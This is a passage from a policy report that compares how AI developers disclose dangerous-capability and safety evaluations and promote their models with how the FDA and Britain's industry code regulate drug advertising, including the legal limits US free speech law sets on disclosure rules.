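Reed and colleagues could compare only companies that had published enough to grade. Others had released no report for their best model or had written too little about chemical and biological tests. The July edition of Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic described over 16 pages, and none for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

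A longer report can have gaps too. The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, which is good practice, but did not test for chemical risk. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so readers should bear its views in mind when using its grades. Its lists of tests may be more useful, since anyone can check them against the companies' own documents.

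The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all failed. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a broader measure, reports that the average score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. However, the index changed its criteria in 2025 and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not directly comparable. It also covers much more than safety. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing, and a company can be open about safety tests but much less so about how it built the model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment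 of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own transparency reports. The index team had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, which does best on the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

If a developer publishes no report, outsiders have nothing to check, though this doesn't prove that the developer skipped the tests or that the model is dangerous. A late report leaves early customers in a similar position, and if the developer has already published the model's weights, it can't take them back when the report reveals a problem. Readers should therefore compare the report's date with the release date and check how long the safety team had to study the results, which STREAM requires developers to state. Rushed tests are less likely to bring out the model's full abilities. Reed and colleagues cite a 2025 Financial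 Times article headlined "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time".

### When a warning also advertises

Some critics complain that developers exaggerate the danger of their models to make them look powerful. The clearest recent dispute concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026) calls it the company's most capable model and reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic kept such models from the public partly because, it said, Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences.

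On the Core Memory podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had his own reasons to play down Mythos. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that US senator Bernie Moreno made a similar complaint in October, accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" before the company's stock market launch.

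Anthropic's best reply is that it gave up sales. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended the company's safety record against another critic by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Anthropic released a version of Mythos on 9 June, only about two months after the announcement, so Amodei was presumably counting from an earlier date or to a later release. Delaying a release loses sales, so it is some evidence of sincerity, but restricting a product to selected customers can also make it more desirable.

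The best critical evidence came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In May, he wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that someone with access to Mythos had scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. The model's report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity flaw. Of the rest, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing".

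Stenberg also gave reasons for caution about this conclusion. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, which left fewer and harder flaws to find. Mythos also found about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. This was one scan of one unusually well-checked program, and a test that does little to draw out a model's skill can understate it, whether a critic or a developer relies on the result.

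UK AISI found stronger support for the warning. Mythos Preview solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's narrow hacking tests, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task, and clearly beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat that trend. So Anthropic was right that its model had become much better at hacking, but the result does not support the idea that Mythos was uniquely dangerous.

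A fair test of that stronger claim would give Mythos and the best available alternatives the same code and the same budget, including programs that no AI tool had scanned before. The programs' maintainers, who have nothing to sell, would count the real flaws. If Mythos found many more of the serious flaws than the alternatives did, the extra alarm was warranted. It would also help if a developer stated before testing which result would make it withhold a model, and which safeguards would let it release the model later. If a developer drops its restrictions when a competitor launches, without adding safeguards, outsiders have reason to doubt the original warning.

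Drug advertising's fair balance rule requires companies to present risks as fully as benefits. It would not settle such cases, because here the risk is part of the sales pitch. A warning that a model has a dangerous ability needs the same evidence as a boast about that ability. The warning can be true even if it helps sell the model, and people who dismissed every warning as marketing would be unprepared when one was true.

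### What developers cannot safely publish

Some details that would let readers check a safety report would also help criminals. Examples from McCaslin and colleagues include instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, methods for the critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Fully describing elicitation can also be risky, because it may teach others how to get dangerous help from the model. Software flaws are dangerous mainly until someone fixes them. Stenberg, for example, kept the details of curl's flaw private until the next version was due in June, and published the full Mythos report on 2 July.

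Biological information may stay dangerous indefinitely, so developers need other ways to support their claims. They can publish a sample question with parts blacked out. STREAM's mock example hides the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but shows the question's structure and its difficulty compared with the rest of the test. For details that must stay secret, STREAM recommends that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. A developer that does this loses no marks for leaving the details out.

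If a company says that "independent experts reviewed our tests", the weight that statement deserves depends on what the experts saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access to a company's internal tests, and the statement could fit any of them. At the lowest level, reviewers get the company's assertions about its results. At the middle level, they also get the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest level, they can read the full internal reports and red-teaming records, which might let them catch a wrong method or a misleading result.

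The reviewer also needs freedom to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for its Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The paper recommends giving developers only narrow rights to remove material and having evaluators explain whether the removals affect their conclusions. That explanation matters because readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained dangerous instructions or an embarrassing result.

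More detailed public reports take more work and carry more risk of leaks, so companies may refuse to take part in such arrangements, and evaluators who depend on voluntary access may hesitate to press them. The public also has to trust the reviewer's judgement of the evidence that stays secret. SecureBio publishes the principles it follows to keep its assessments independent and has released some of its findings separately from the developers, so readers can compare them with the developers' own accounts.

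## How drug promotion is regulated, and how well it works

The United States and New Zealand are the only developed countries that let companies advertise prescription drugs freely to the public, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. American regulators have therefore had to work out in detail what a seller may tell people who can't check its claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) polices advertisements for prescription drugs, and the Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer protection agency, covers those for over-the-counter drugs.

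### The label comes first

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to give the FDA substantial evidence that the drug works for each use it wants to name. The FDA's advertising regulation, *21 CFR Part 202*, describes this evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug is effective. This usually means trials that compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't.

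When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, a document of many pages that sets out the approved uses, the doses, the side effects and the patients who should not take the drug. An advertisement may not recommend or suggest any use that isn't in the label. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company can't promote those uses.

Reviewers can compare an advertisement with the drug's label. In May 2026 the FDA objected to two emails that QOL Medical had sent to doctors about Sucraid, a treatment for a rare enzyme deficiency. The emails asked whether the doctors had patients with "unresolved IBS-like symptoms". Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) is far more common than the enzyme deficiency. Sucraid's label doesn't include IBS, so the FDA could object without running a trial or arguing about whether the drug might help. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion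 Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent FDA letters, describes this case and several others discussed below.

Companies must also narrow broad claims to match the drug's label. A company that calls its drug an antibacterial must name types of infection it treats. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that calls a model good at programming would have to name the languages and kinds of task, but there would be no approved list to check them against.

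### True statement and fair balance

Under paragraph (e)(5) of the regulation, an advertisement must give a "true statement" about the drug's side effects, its effectiveness and who should avoid it. It fails this requirement if it is false or misleading on any of those subjects, or if it leaves out facts that matter given its claims or the possible effects of taking the drug as suggested. It also fails if it lacks fair balance, which happens when the company describes the benefits at length and the risks only briefly.

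An advertisement achieves fair balance if its information on risks is "comparable in depth and detail" with its claims about effectiveness or safety, even if the two don't get equal time. Presentation also matters, including type size, contrast and layout. In June 2026 the FDA objected to two videos for the cancer treatment Photofrin that showed the benefits in large text with colourful animation, and the serious warnings in small, still text for about five seconds at the end.

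A company can't correct a misleading passage by putting accurate information elsewhere in the advertisement. Any qualification a headline needs must appear with it, though it can be short if it points to a fuller discussion. Google's 2023 Gemini video, which had one of its two disclaimers behind a "more" link, would have had trouble meeting this rule. In March 2026, the FDA objected to a similar arrangement on a web page for Lucemyra, an opioid withdrawal drug, where readers had to click on a heading to see the safety information.

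### The listed misleading practices

The regulation also lists specific practices. Paragraph (e)(6) has 20 that make an advertisement misleading, although a company can ask the FDA to waive one for a particular advertisement by showing that the advertisement isn't misleading. Paragraph (e)(7) has another 13 that can make an advertisement misleading, depending on the case. Five of them have close counterparts in AI.

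| Practice in the drug rules | Paragraph | Counterpart in AI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that a drug is safer or more effective than another without substantial evidence | (e)(6)(ii) | Comparing two models that had different scaffolds |
| Selecting information so that a drug looks safer than anyone has shown it to be | (e)(6)(iv) | Reporting only the least alarming of several safety tests |
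| Using favourable data from patients who took a different dose from the recommended one | (e)(6)(xvii) | Quoting a score from a variant that customers can't get |
| Presenting animal or laboratory results as if they had proven significance for patients | (e)(6)(vii) | Presenting a simulation or benchmark score as proof of ability at real work |
| Searching the data afterwards for findings that the study doesn't soundly support | (e)(7)(iii) | Choosing the measure of success after seeing the results |

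The dose rule is easy to apply because the label states the recommended dose. AI models have no official recommended setting, so a developer that reports a score at maximum reasoning effort can't be shown to have departed from one.

Comparisons between drugs are harder to judge, even with a label. In May 2026 the FDA objected to a television advertisement for the leukaemia drug Brukinsa, partly because it suggested that the drug was safer for the heart than a rival. In the company's trial data comparing the two drugs, the difference in one heart rhythm disorder was statistically significant by a standard set before the trial. The FDA replied that the trial was too small to establish a difference that mattered to patients. A company could reasonably answer that a planned comparison with a significant result is real evidence. Advertisers can use the list to anticipate such disputes, but not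 to resolve them.

### What a television advertisement must include

A printed advertisement must carry a "brief summary" of the drug's risks, which for many drugs is several pages long. A television or radio advertisement must state the major risks aloud (the "major statement"). It must also include the brief summary unless the company makes "adequate provision" for people to get the full label elsewhere.

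The adequate provision allowance dates from 1969, but companies rarely used it until the FDA explained in 1997 how to satisfy it. They could send viewers to a website, a free telephone number, a printed advertisement or a doctor. This guidance made broadcast drug advertising commercially practical, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026).

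Newer standards require companies to present the major statement in plain language and make it as easy to follow as the rest of the soundtrack. On television, the words must also appear on screen as the narrator speaks them, without pictures or sounds that are likely to distract viewers. The legal requirement behind these standards took effect in March 2008. The FDA proposed its rule two years later and finished it in November 2023, and companies had until 20 November 2024 to comply, according to *FDA issues new standards for DTC prescription drug ads* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. If an AI rule also took 16 years to go from statute to practice, it would come several generations of models too late.

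### Filing at first use

Companies have to send promotional material to the FDA with Form 2253 when they first publish it, but they don't have to wait for an answer. Failure to file is itself a violation. In its letter to the maker of Lucemyra, the FDA noted that the company had not filed its web page and also objected to the page's content.

Drug advertisements do not usually need advance approval. The FDA can require it for a particular drug if information emerges that the drug may kill or seriously harm people and the medical literature has not widely publicised it, the FDA tells the company to include the information in its advertisements, and the company fails to offer an adequate plan for doing so. Companies can also ask the FDA to comment on a draft. If the FDA clears the draft and later changes its mind, it must give the company reasonable time to correct the advertisement before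 taking action.

This arrangement is fast and cheap, and it doesn't require a government office to approve every advertisement before publication. But a misleading advertisement can run for months before anyone objects.

### Promotion before approval

Companies have a reason to promote a drug before the FDA approves it, since doctors who have already heard good things about it may prescribe it sooner. A separate regulation, 21 CFR 312.7(a), forbids companies to claim that an experimental drug is safe or effective when promoting it. They may still exchange scientific information, including by publishing their findings in the press.

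At the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting in San Francisco in May 2026, Alar Pharmaceuticals had a booth promoting ALA-3000, a slow-release ketamine injection for depression that has resisted other treatments. A reviewer from the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion saw the display and a brochure in the exhibition hall. In the brochure, Alar claimed "No abuse signals" and said the drug could remove the need to monitor patients for at least two hours after a dose. The brochure also appeared to show that Alar had tested ALA-3000 only in Phase 1 trials, which are small early studies mainly of safety and dosing.

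In a letter signed on 21 August, the FDA told Alar that nobody had established these conclusions about safety and effectiveness. Ketamine is a controlled drug with known risks of sedation, slowed breathing and abuse. The booth had no notice that ALA-3000 was experimental, and it stood near booths for approved products. The FDA asked Alar to respond within 15 working days with a list of similar promotions and a plan for stopping them.

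Whether a claim counts as science or promotion depends heavily on context. Alar could have presented its Phase 1 results as a scientific finding, with the number of patients and a clear statement that the drug was experimental. Calling the drug a breakthrough at a sales booth was promotion, even if every observation in the brochure was accurate for the patients studied.

The FDA rarely enforces this ban. Wicks, Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *OPDP's Latest Reminder on Preapproval Promotion*, count the Alar letter as the drug promotion office's first on the subject since February 2022. They warn that if a company promotes a drug before approval, competitors can also sue for false advertising, investors can sue if the FDA later rejects a claimed advantage, and FDA reviewers who have seen the claims may insist on a more cautious label.

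### From letter to court

The FDA usually starts with an untitled letter, which describes the violation and asks the company to stop. A warning letter is more serious and normally warns of possible legal action if the company doesn't correct the problem. Tiber Creek Group's *FDA Regulation of DTC Drug Advertising* (2026) also lists product seizures and criminal penalties, which require court action.

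These later steps matter because an unlawful advertisement affects the legal status of the drug itself. Under the regulation, it makes the company's stock of the drug "misbranded", including stock already on its way to customers, and selling a misbranded drug is illegal. The company therefore risks much more than the cost of withdrawing a commercial, so its lawyers may take a letter seriously even when it imposes no fine.

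### How accurate are the advertisements?

Researchers have checked drug advertisements against the rules and found many failures. In a 2011 study in *PLoS ONE*, Deborah Korenstein and colleagues checked 83 advertisements from medical journals published in November 2008 against the FDA's 20 criteria for identifying misleading advertisements. Only 15 (18 percent) passed on every criterion. Another 41 failed at least one, and the remaining 27 gave too little information to judge. More than half didn't put a number on the drug's serious risks.

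In a 2014 paper, Adrienne Faerber and David Kreling examined 168 television advertisements that ran during evening news programmes from 2008 to 2010, half for prescription drugs and half for non-prescription drugs. They compared the claim that each advertisement emphasised most with the evidence. They judged 33 percent of these claims objectively true, 57 percent potentially misleading and 10 percent false. "Potentially misleading" claims included those that left out important information, exaggerated, stated opinions or linked the drug to an attractive way of life.

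Prescription drugs did better than the average. Of their main claims, 43 percent were objectively true, 55 percent were potentially misleading and 2 percent were false. For drugs sold without a prescription, only 23 percent were objectively true. This comparison is about as close as the evidence comes to a test of the FDA's system, because the two groups of advertisements ran on the same programmes under different regulators. It is a weak test because the products differ, and prescription drugs have more trial evidence behind them regardless of who regulates their advertising. The pattern is still plausible, since approval and a label make an outright falsehood easy to catch but help much less with a true claim that leaves a false impression.

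Both studies are more than a decade old and relied on the researchers' own judgement, which the FDA might not always share. The evidence the FDA cited in September 2025, when it announced a crackdown on misleading advertisements, is also more than a decade old. The FDA said that all drug company posts on social media mentioned benefits but only 33 percent mentioned possible harms, and that 88 percent of advertisements for top-selling drugs came from people and organisations that ignored fair balance.

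*FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads* (Levy, 2025) traced the first figure to posts from 2013 and 2014 and the second to YouTube videos posted in a single month of 2009. Levy is a lawyer at a firm that advises drug companies, but the dates are easy to check and the criticism is fair. The FDA would probably object if an advertiser used data this old to support a claim about today's patients. The 88 percent figure has another problem, since many of those who posted the videos may not have been drug companies.

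### Letters as a measure of enforcement

Judging by the number of letters the FDA sent, its enforcement against drug advertising had almost stopped by 2023 and 2024. The agency said it once sent more than a hundred warning letters a year, but sent one in 2023 and none in 2024. Those figures leave out untitled letters. A government fact sheet quoted in Mondaq's *FDA Announces Crackdown on Deceptive Drug Advertising* lists three enforcement letters of all kinds for 2023, down from more than 130 a year in the 1990s. Latham & Watkins count five untitled letters in 2024.

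That doesn't show whether advertisements had become worse, because the number of letters would also fall if companies had learned to comply or if the FDA had fewer people reading advertisements. The FDA also said that misleading advertisements were rare when it sent a hundred letters a year, and Levy asks what all those letters were about. Estimating how often companies break the rules requires knowing how many advertisements the FDA checked and how it chose them. Without that information, a count of letters is hard to interpret, as OpenAI's 372 mathematical results were before anyone knew how many problems the model had tried.

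The crackdown began on 9 September 2025, when President Trump signed a memorandum on drug advertising. The FDA said it was sending thousands of general warnings to drug companies and about 100 letters ordering particular companies to stop. A week later, the agency had posted 40 untitled letters and 35 warning letters, all dated 9 September (Levy and Wicks, 2025, *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters*).

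The pace then varied considerably. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports that the Video Advertising Bureau, television's trade group, counted 296 letters between the start of the crackdown and 30 September 2026. Of these, 212 were warning letters, 201 of them about drug websites. Only 52 letters named television advertisements, and 48 of those were the milder untitled kind. The group has an interest in showing that the problem is online, though the letters it counted are public. Covington found that the drug promotion office posted ten untitled letters and no warning letters in the second quarter of 2026, so the total depends heavily on the months and FDA offices included.

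Enforcement has clearly revived, but it is still unknown whether advertisements have become more accurate. The share of television drug commercials running 45 seconds or more rose from 68 percent to 80 percent in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, but Rijo points out that most of this change came before the crackdown. To tell whether accuracy has improved, somebody would need to repeat a study like Faerber and Kreling's with advertisements from before and after September 2025.

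### The 2026 letters on net impression

Many of the 2026 letters concern an advertisement's net impression, which is what a reasonable member of the audience takes from the advertisement as a whole. In several cases the FDA objected even though the company had published the correct information.

According to the website for Niktimvo, a drug that treats a complication of transplants, 75 percent of people (59 of 79) had a response. All 59 responses were partial. The page defined "partial" and "complete", but the FDA thought readers would still overestimate the benefit. The FDA also questioned the phrase "fast and lasting responses", because the median response lasted 1.9 months before the patient got worse, died or started another treatment.

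The maker of the heart drug Amvuttra claimed on the drug's website that patients taking it had a 36 percent lower risk of death over three and a half years. By the end of that period, every patient who had started on a placebo had switched to Amvuttra, so the trial no longer had a comparison group. The company added a disclaimer that it had not planned this analysis when it designed the trial, and that something other than the drug might explain part of the result. The FDA decided that the disclaimer did not correct the impression of a proven benefit.

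The FDA also considers an advertisement's images. The Brukinsa advertisement showed a woman crossing a narrow bridge and later smiling on a mountaintop. The FDA took the scenes and voiceover together as a promise of a better emotional and physical life, which the trials had not established. AGG's *Don't Stop Me Now*, another law firm's advice to drug companies, concludes that fine print won't make up for a misleading net impression.

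These letters contain the FDA's allegations, which no court had tested when the agency posted the letters. The approach also gives officials a lot of discretion, since people can reasonably disagree about what a mountaintop in an ad implies. But a rule that applied only to individual sentences would have missed the Niktimvo claim, because the percentage was correct and the definitions were on the page.

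### The planned end of adequate provision

The administration also wants to abolish the adequate provision allowance, which it calls a loophole. Broadcast advertisements would then have to include the full summary of risks. In July 2026 the government's regulatory agenda listed December as the publication date for a proposal called "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising."

Adequate provision remains the law for now, and the FDA does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026. *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026) described the rule on 11 November as still in its early stages. Publication would open a public comment period, typically 60 to 90 days, and the FDA would then have to write a final rule.

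Critics argue that the change would in effect ban broadcast drug advertisements, because few companies could afford to read out several pages of risks on television. In *Coming Soon*, Levy and Wasserstein (2026) add that the FDA used to give the opposite advice for printed consumer summaries, telling companies to focus on the most important risks and strongly recommending against copying out the full list. That advice seems even more relevant to television, because viewers can't reread a commercial. Zywicki, a law professor, quotes the FDA's own expectation of "a decrease or cessation of product advertising" and argues that the rule would violate the constitutional protection of commercial speech.

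The administration denies that it is planning a ban. It says the change would give consumers the complete safety information they need for an informed decision, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). Critics doubt the denial because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had earlier called for an outright ban.

Others openly call for a ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public. The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA for one in July 2026, arguing that the harms of this advertising outweigh any benefits and that neither better rules nor stronger enforcement can fix those harms. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill with the same aim.

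The critics are right that more disclosure can leave people less well informed. A short list of serious risks in plain words is likely to inform them better than a complete list. Banning the advertisements would be a more honest way to end them than requiring more disclosure. Public Citizen asks the harder question of whether any disclosure can make up for a skilfully made commercial, and the 2026 letters suggest that the FDA itself often finds disclosures inadequate.

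### Britain's industry code

Britain bans the advertising of prescription drugs to the public, so its rules mostly concern promotion to doctors and other health professionals. The industry does much of the day-to-day regulation itself, through a code run by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry. A separate body, the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority, rules on complaints from competitors, doctors and members of the public, and publishes its decisions. The government's medicines regulator has its own legal powers, which it can use if needed.

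The code requires each company to have a qualified person certify promotional material before using it. This provides a check before publication, which the American system mostly lacks, but the person checking works for the company. A company that breaks the code must pay a charge and promise to stop, and the association can suspend it in serious cases. In 2023 the association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years over courses for health professionals that promoted its weight-loss drug without making the company's role clear.

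An industry code can move faster than a government rule, and competitors have the knowledge and motive to spot dubious claims. But Novo Nordisk kept selling its drugs throughout the suspension. The code also works alongside drug approval and a legal ban on advertising to the public, so it is hard to judge from its record how well an industry code would work without them.

### What AI has and lacks

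Each of these drug rules depends on something that medicine already has, and AI has only some of it.

| Drug rule | Problem it solves | What it needs | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for stated uses | Companies sell products before anyone else has checked the evidence | A regulator that reviews evidence before sale, and a limited list of uses | Mostly no. Most models go on sale without approval and have thousands of uses |
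| Approved label | Readers have nothing reliable to compare a claim with | A statement of uses and limits that an outsider has checked | No. Developers write their own model cards |
| Fair balance | Advertisements dwell on benefits and play down risks | An agreed account of the main risks | Partly. Safety reports describe risks, but their coverage varies, and a warning can also promote the model |
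| List of misleading practices | Companies and regulators argue from scratch about each trick | Agreed standards for a sound test | Partly. Guidance exists, but most of it is voluntary |
| Risk statement in broadcasts | Viewers see the advertisement but never the fine print | A few important facts that fit into a short film | Yes, for many demonstrations. Playback speed and human control fit on a screen |
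| Filing at first use | The regulator doesn't know what companies are telling people | An office that collects and reads the material | Partly. Developers have the material, but no office routinely collects it |
| Ban on promotion before approval | Companies create demand for unproven products | A clear point at which a product stops being experimental | No. Developers choose their own release dates |
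| Letters backed by the courts | Companies can ignore a polite request | An agency with expert staff and legal powers | Partly. Consumer protection agencies can act on deceptive advertising, but they don't specialise in AI |

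## Which statements a rule should cover

Developers publish advertisements, research and warnings about the same model, often on the same day, so anyone writing a rule has to decide which of these count as promotion. One workable test, which is a proposal and not existing law, would count a claim as promotion if the developer, or someone it pays, makes it to people who might buy, use or invest in the developer's products, and if evidence could show it to be wrong.

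A statement's audience and purpose help separate promotion from research. Requiring a testable claim leaves out slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) classes this slogan as puffery, or praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously.

### Seven kinds of statement

Product advertisements are the easiest case for a rule, because they are openly meant to sell something. The main argument against a new rule is that fraud is already illegal. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, by the American free speech group FIRE, urges lawmakers to enforce existing law before they restrict more speech. Enforcing existing law would not be enough, because many misleading claims are true statements that leave out an important condition. A specific rule could tell developers in advance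 which conditions to state.

The rule should usually cover launch videos too, even if they never mention a price, because viewers treat the footage as proof, as they did with Google's Gemini video. Some videos are research records or visions of the future, and a university group that films its robot for a conference may have nothing to sell. But if a company has a product on sale or on the way, the rule should cover its video unless the company clearly presents it as a concept.

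There are good reasons for a rule to cover benchmark tables in launch posts, even though they look more like science than advertising and researchers disagree about what many benchmarks measure. Customers read the table on a page that offers them the model, and whether the developer ran each test as described is a matter of fact. Such a rule could lead cautious lawyers to replace the numbers with vague praise that nobody can check. It could reduce that risk by protecting developers who report a score accurately and state the conditions that matter beside it.

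The rule should not cover the developer's technical papers. Researchers need to be able to publish tentative findings that turn out to be wrong, and a developer that fears penalties can publish less, including about dangers. But a paper released on launch day can also serve as marketing, and a blanket exemption would encourage companies to move their sales claims into papers. The rule could exempt the paper but cover any figure the company takes from it for a launch post. It would exempt OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, for example, but cover a sales page that boasted of 372 results.

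A rule should treat different statements in a safety report differently. If a company cites its report to reassure customers that a model can't help make a weapon, the rule should cover that claim. The discussion of the methods behind the claim should have the same freedom as a research paper.

An executive's social media post can reach more people than an advertisement. Elon Musk promoted Tesla's 2016 self-driving film on Twitter, and a rule limited to company accounts would have missed that. But executives also post predictions, jokes and political opinions, so a rule on capability claims should cover only statements of present fact about the company's own systems. It would apply to "our robot folded this shirt by itself," even with "I think" in front, but not to "Robots will do most housework by 2035."

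Results from a model that isn't on sale are the hardest case. The public has good reason to hear what leading companies have built, but an impressive result also helps sell the company's other products and its shares, and outsiders usually can't check it. Drug companies aren't allowed to promote an experimental drug as safe or effective until it is approved. A similar ban would be a mistake for AI, because it would suppress useful news and, since AI models have no approval date, would have no obvious end. It would be better to let developers announce such results, require them to say that the model is unavailable, and apply the rule when they use the results to promote the company or its products.

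### What US free speech law allows

The First Amendment limits how a US rule could regulate these seven kinds of statement. Courts treat advertising as "commercial speech", which the government may regulate more freely than other speech. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech that proposes a commercial transaction, but courts disagree about how much further the category extends (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). Product advertisements clearly qualify and launch posts probably do, but it is less certain that results from an unreleased model would.

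#### Central Hudson: restrictions on advertising

In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities' advertisements encouraging people to use more power. It held that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. To restrict truthful commercial speech, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

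An AI rule could therefore forbid misleading capability claims outright. A ban on all sped-up robot videos would be much harder to defend, because a label giving the playback speed would keep viewers from being misled about how fast the robot moves.

#### Zauderer and NIFLA: required disclosures

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Governments may compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. This is the most useful precedent for an AI rule because it would support requiring a company to state that a person was steering the robot in a demonstration, or that a score came from a version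 customers can't get.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that required centres opposed to abortion to post notices about services that included abortion. It refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test because abortion is a controversial topic. Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe decisions against mandatory cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate, made because scientists disagreed about the risk. A compulsory notice that "benchmarks do not measure real ability" would be open to the same challenge. A notice that the model had four attempts at each question should be safer, because it reports a fact rather than a disputed judgement.

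A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI is testing how far these precedents protect AI disclosure laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, partly because the law had little to do with misleading advertising. xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a summary of the case by the policy group CAIDP.

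The judge's reasoning supports requiring disclosures that correct a company's own advertisement. A rule that applies only when a developer makes a capability claim would be close to the facts of *Zauderer*, while a general duty to publish test results would be further from them. Some judges and companies want to limit *Zauderer* to cases of deception. Even if they succeed, courts could still uphold a disclosure requirement tied to a misleading claim.

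#### Caronia: truthful claims about other uses

A jury convicted Alfred Caronia, a drug sales representative, of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug after he spoke to doctors about uses that the FDA had not approved. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction, holding that the drug law does not criminalise truthful, non-misleading promotion of approved drugs for unapproved uses. The law firm Debevoise's note *Second Circuit Concludes Truthful Off-Label Promotion Is Not Unlawful* (2012) points out that the decision binds courts in only three states.

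*Caronia* makes it risky to copy the FDA's system of approved uses. If officials listed the approved uses for each AI model and forbade developers to mention any others, a developer with good evidence for an unlisted use could cite the decision to argue that the rule suppressed the truth. A developer whose claim was misleading could not rely on the decision in this way.

#### ONY: scientific conclusions

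*ONY v. Cornerstone* comes closest to the problem of selective reporting. ONY and Chiesi sold competing treatments for premature babies with breathing difficulties. Chiesi paid for a database comparing the products, and doctors it had hired used the data to report at conferences in 2007 that babies given Chiesi's product had a 20 percent lower death rate and 15 percent shorter hospital stays. In 2011 the doctors published the death rates in a scientific journal but left out the hospital stays. ONY sued, arguing that the missing data would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with.

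The appeals court dismissed the case. Judge Lynch reasoned in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013) that other scientists can judge a disputed conclusion if the authors did not invent their data and described their data and methods accurately. Companies may quote such a paper in promotional material, as long as the excerpts don't mislead readers about its conclusions.

The decision would protect most honest technical papers, even ones that leave out data a critic considers essential. It might not protect a paper that describes only the best of 27 model variants, because its description of the method would arguably be inaccurate. Launch posts have a weaker claim to this protection because the court relied on expert readers who could examine the methods and reply, and many customers can't do either. The law professor Tushnet (2013) noted in *Disputed scientific conclusions not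 actionable under Lanham Act* that later courts might limit the ruling to claims made to specialised audiences.

The excerpt rule leaves a gap. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, raised the concern that marketers could freely use a weak comparison once it had passed peer review. An AI developer could do the same by accurately quoting its own flawed paper. But *ONY* was a competitor's claim for damages, and the court did not decide whether a regulator may require a company to add a missing fact to its advertising.

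### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

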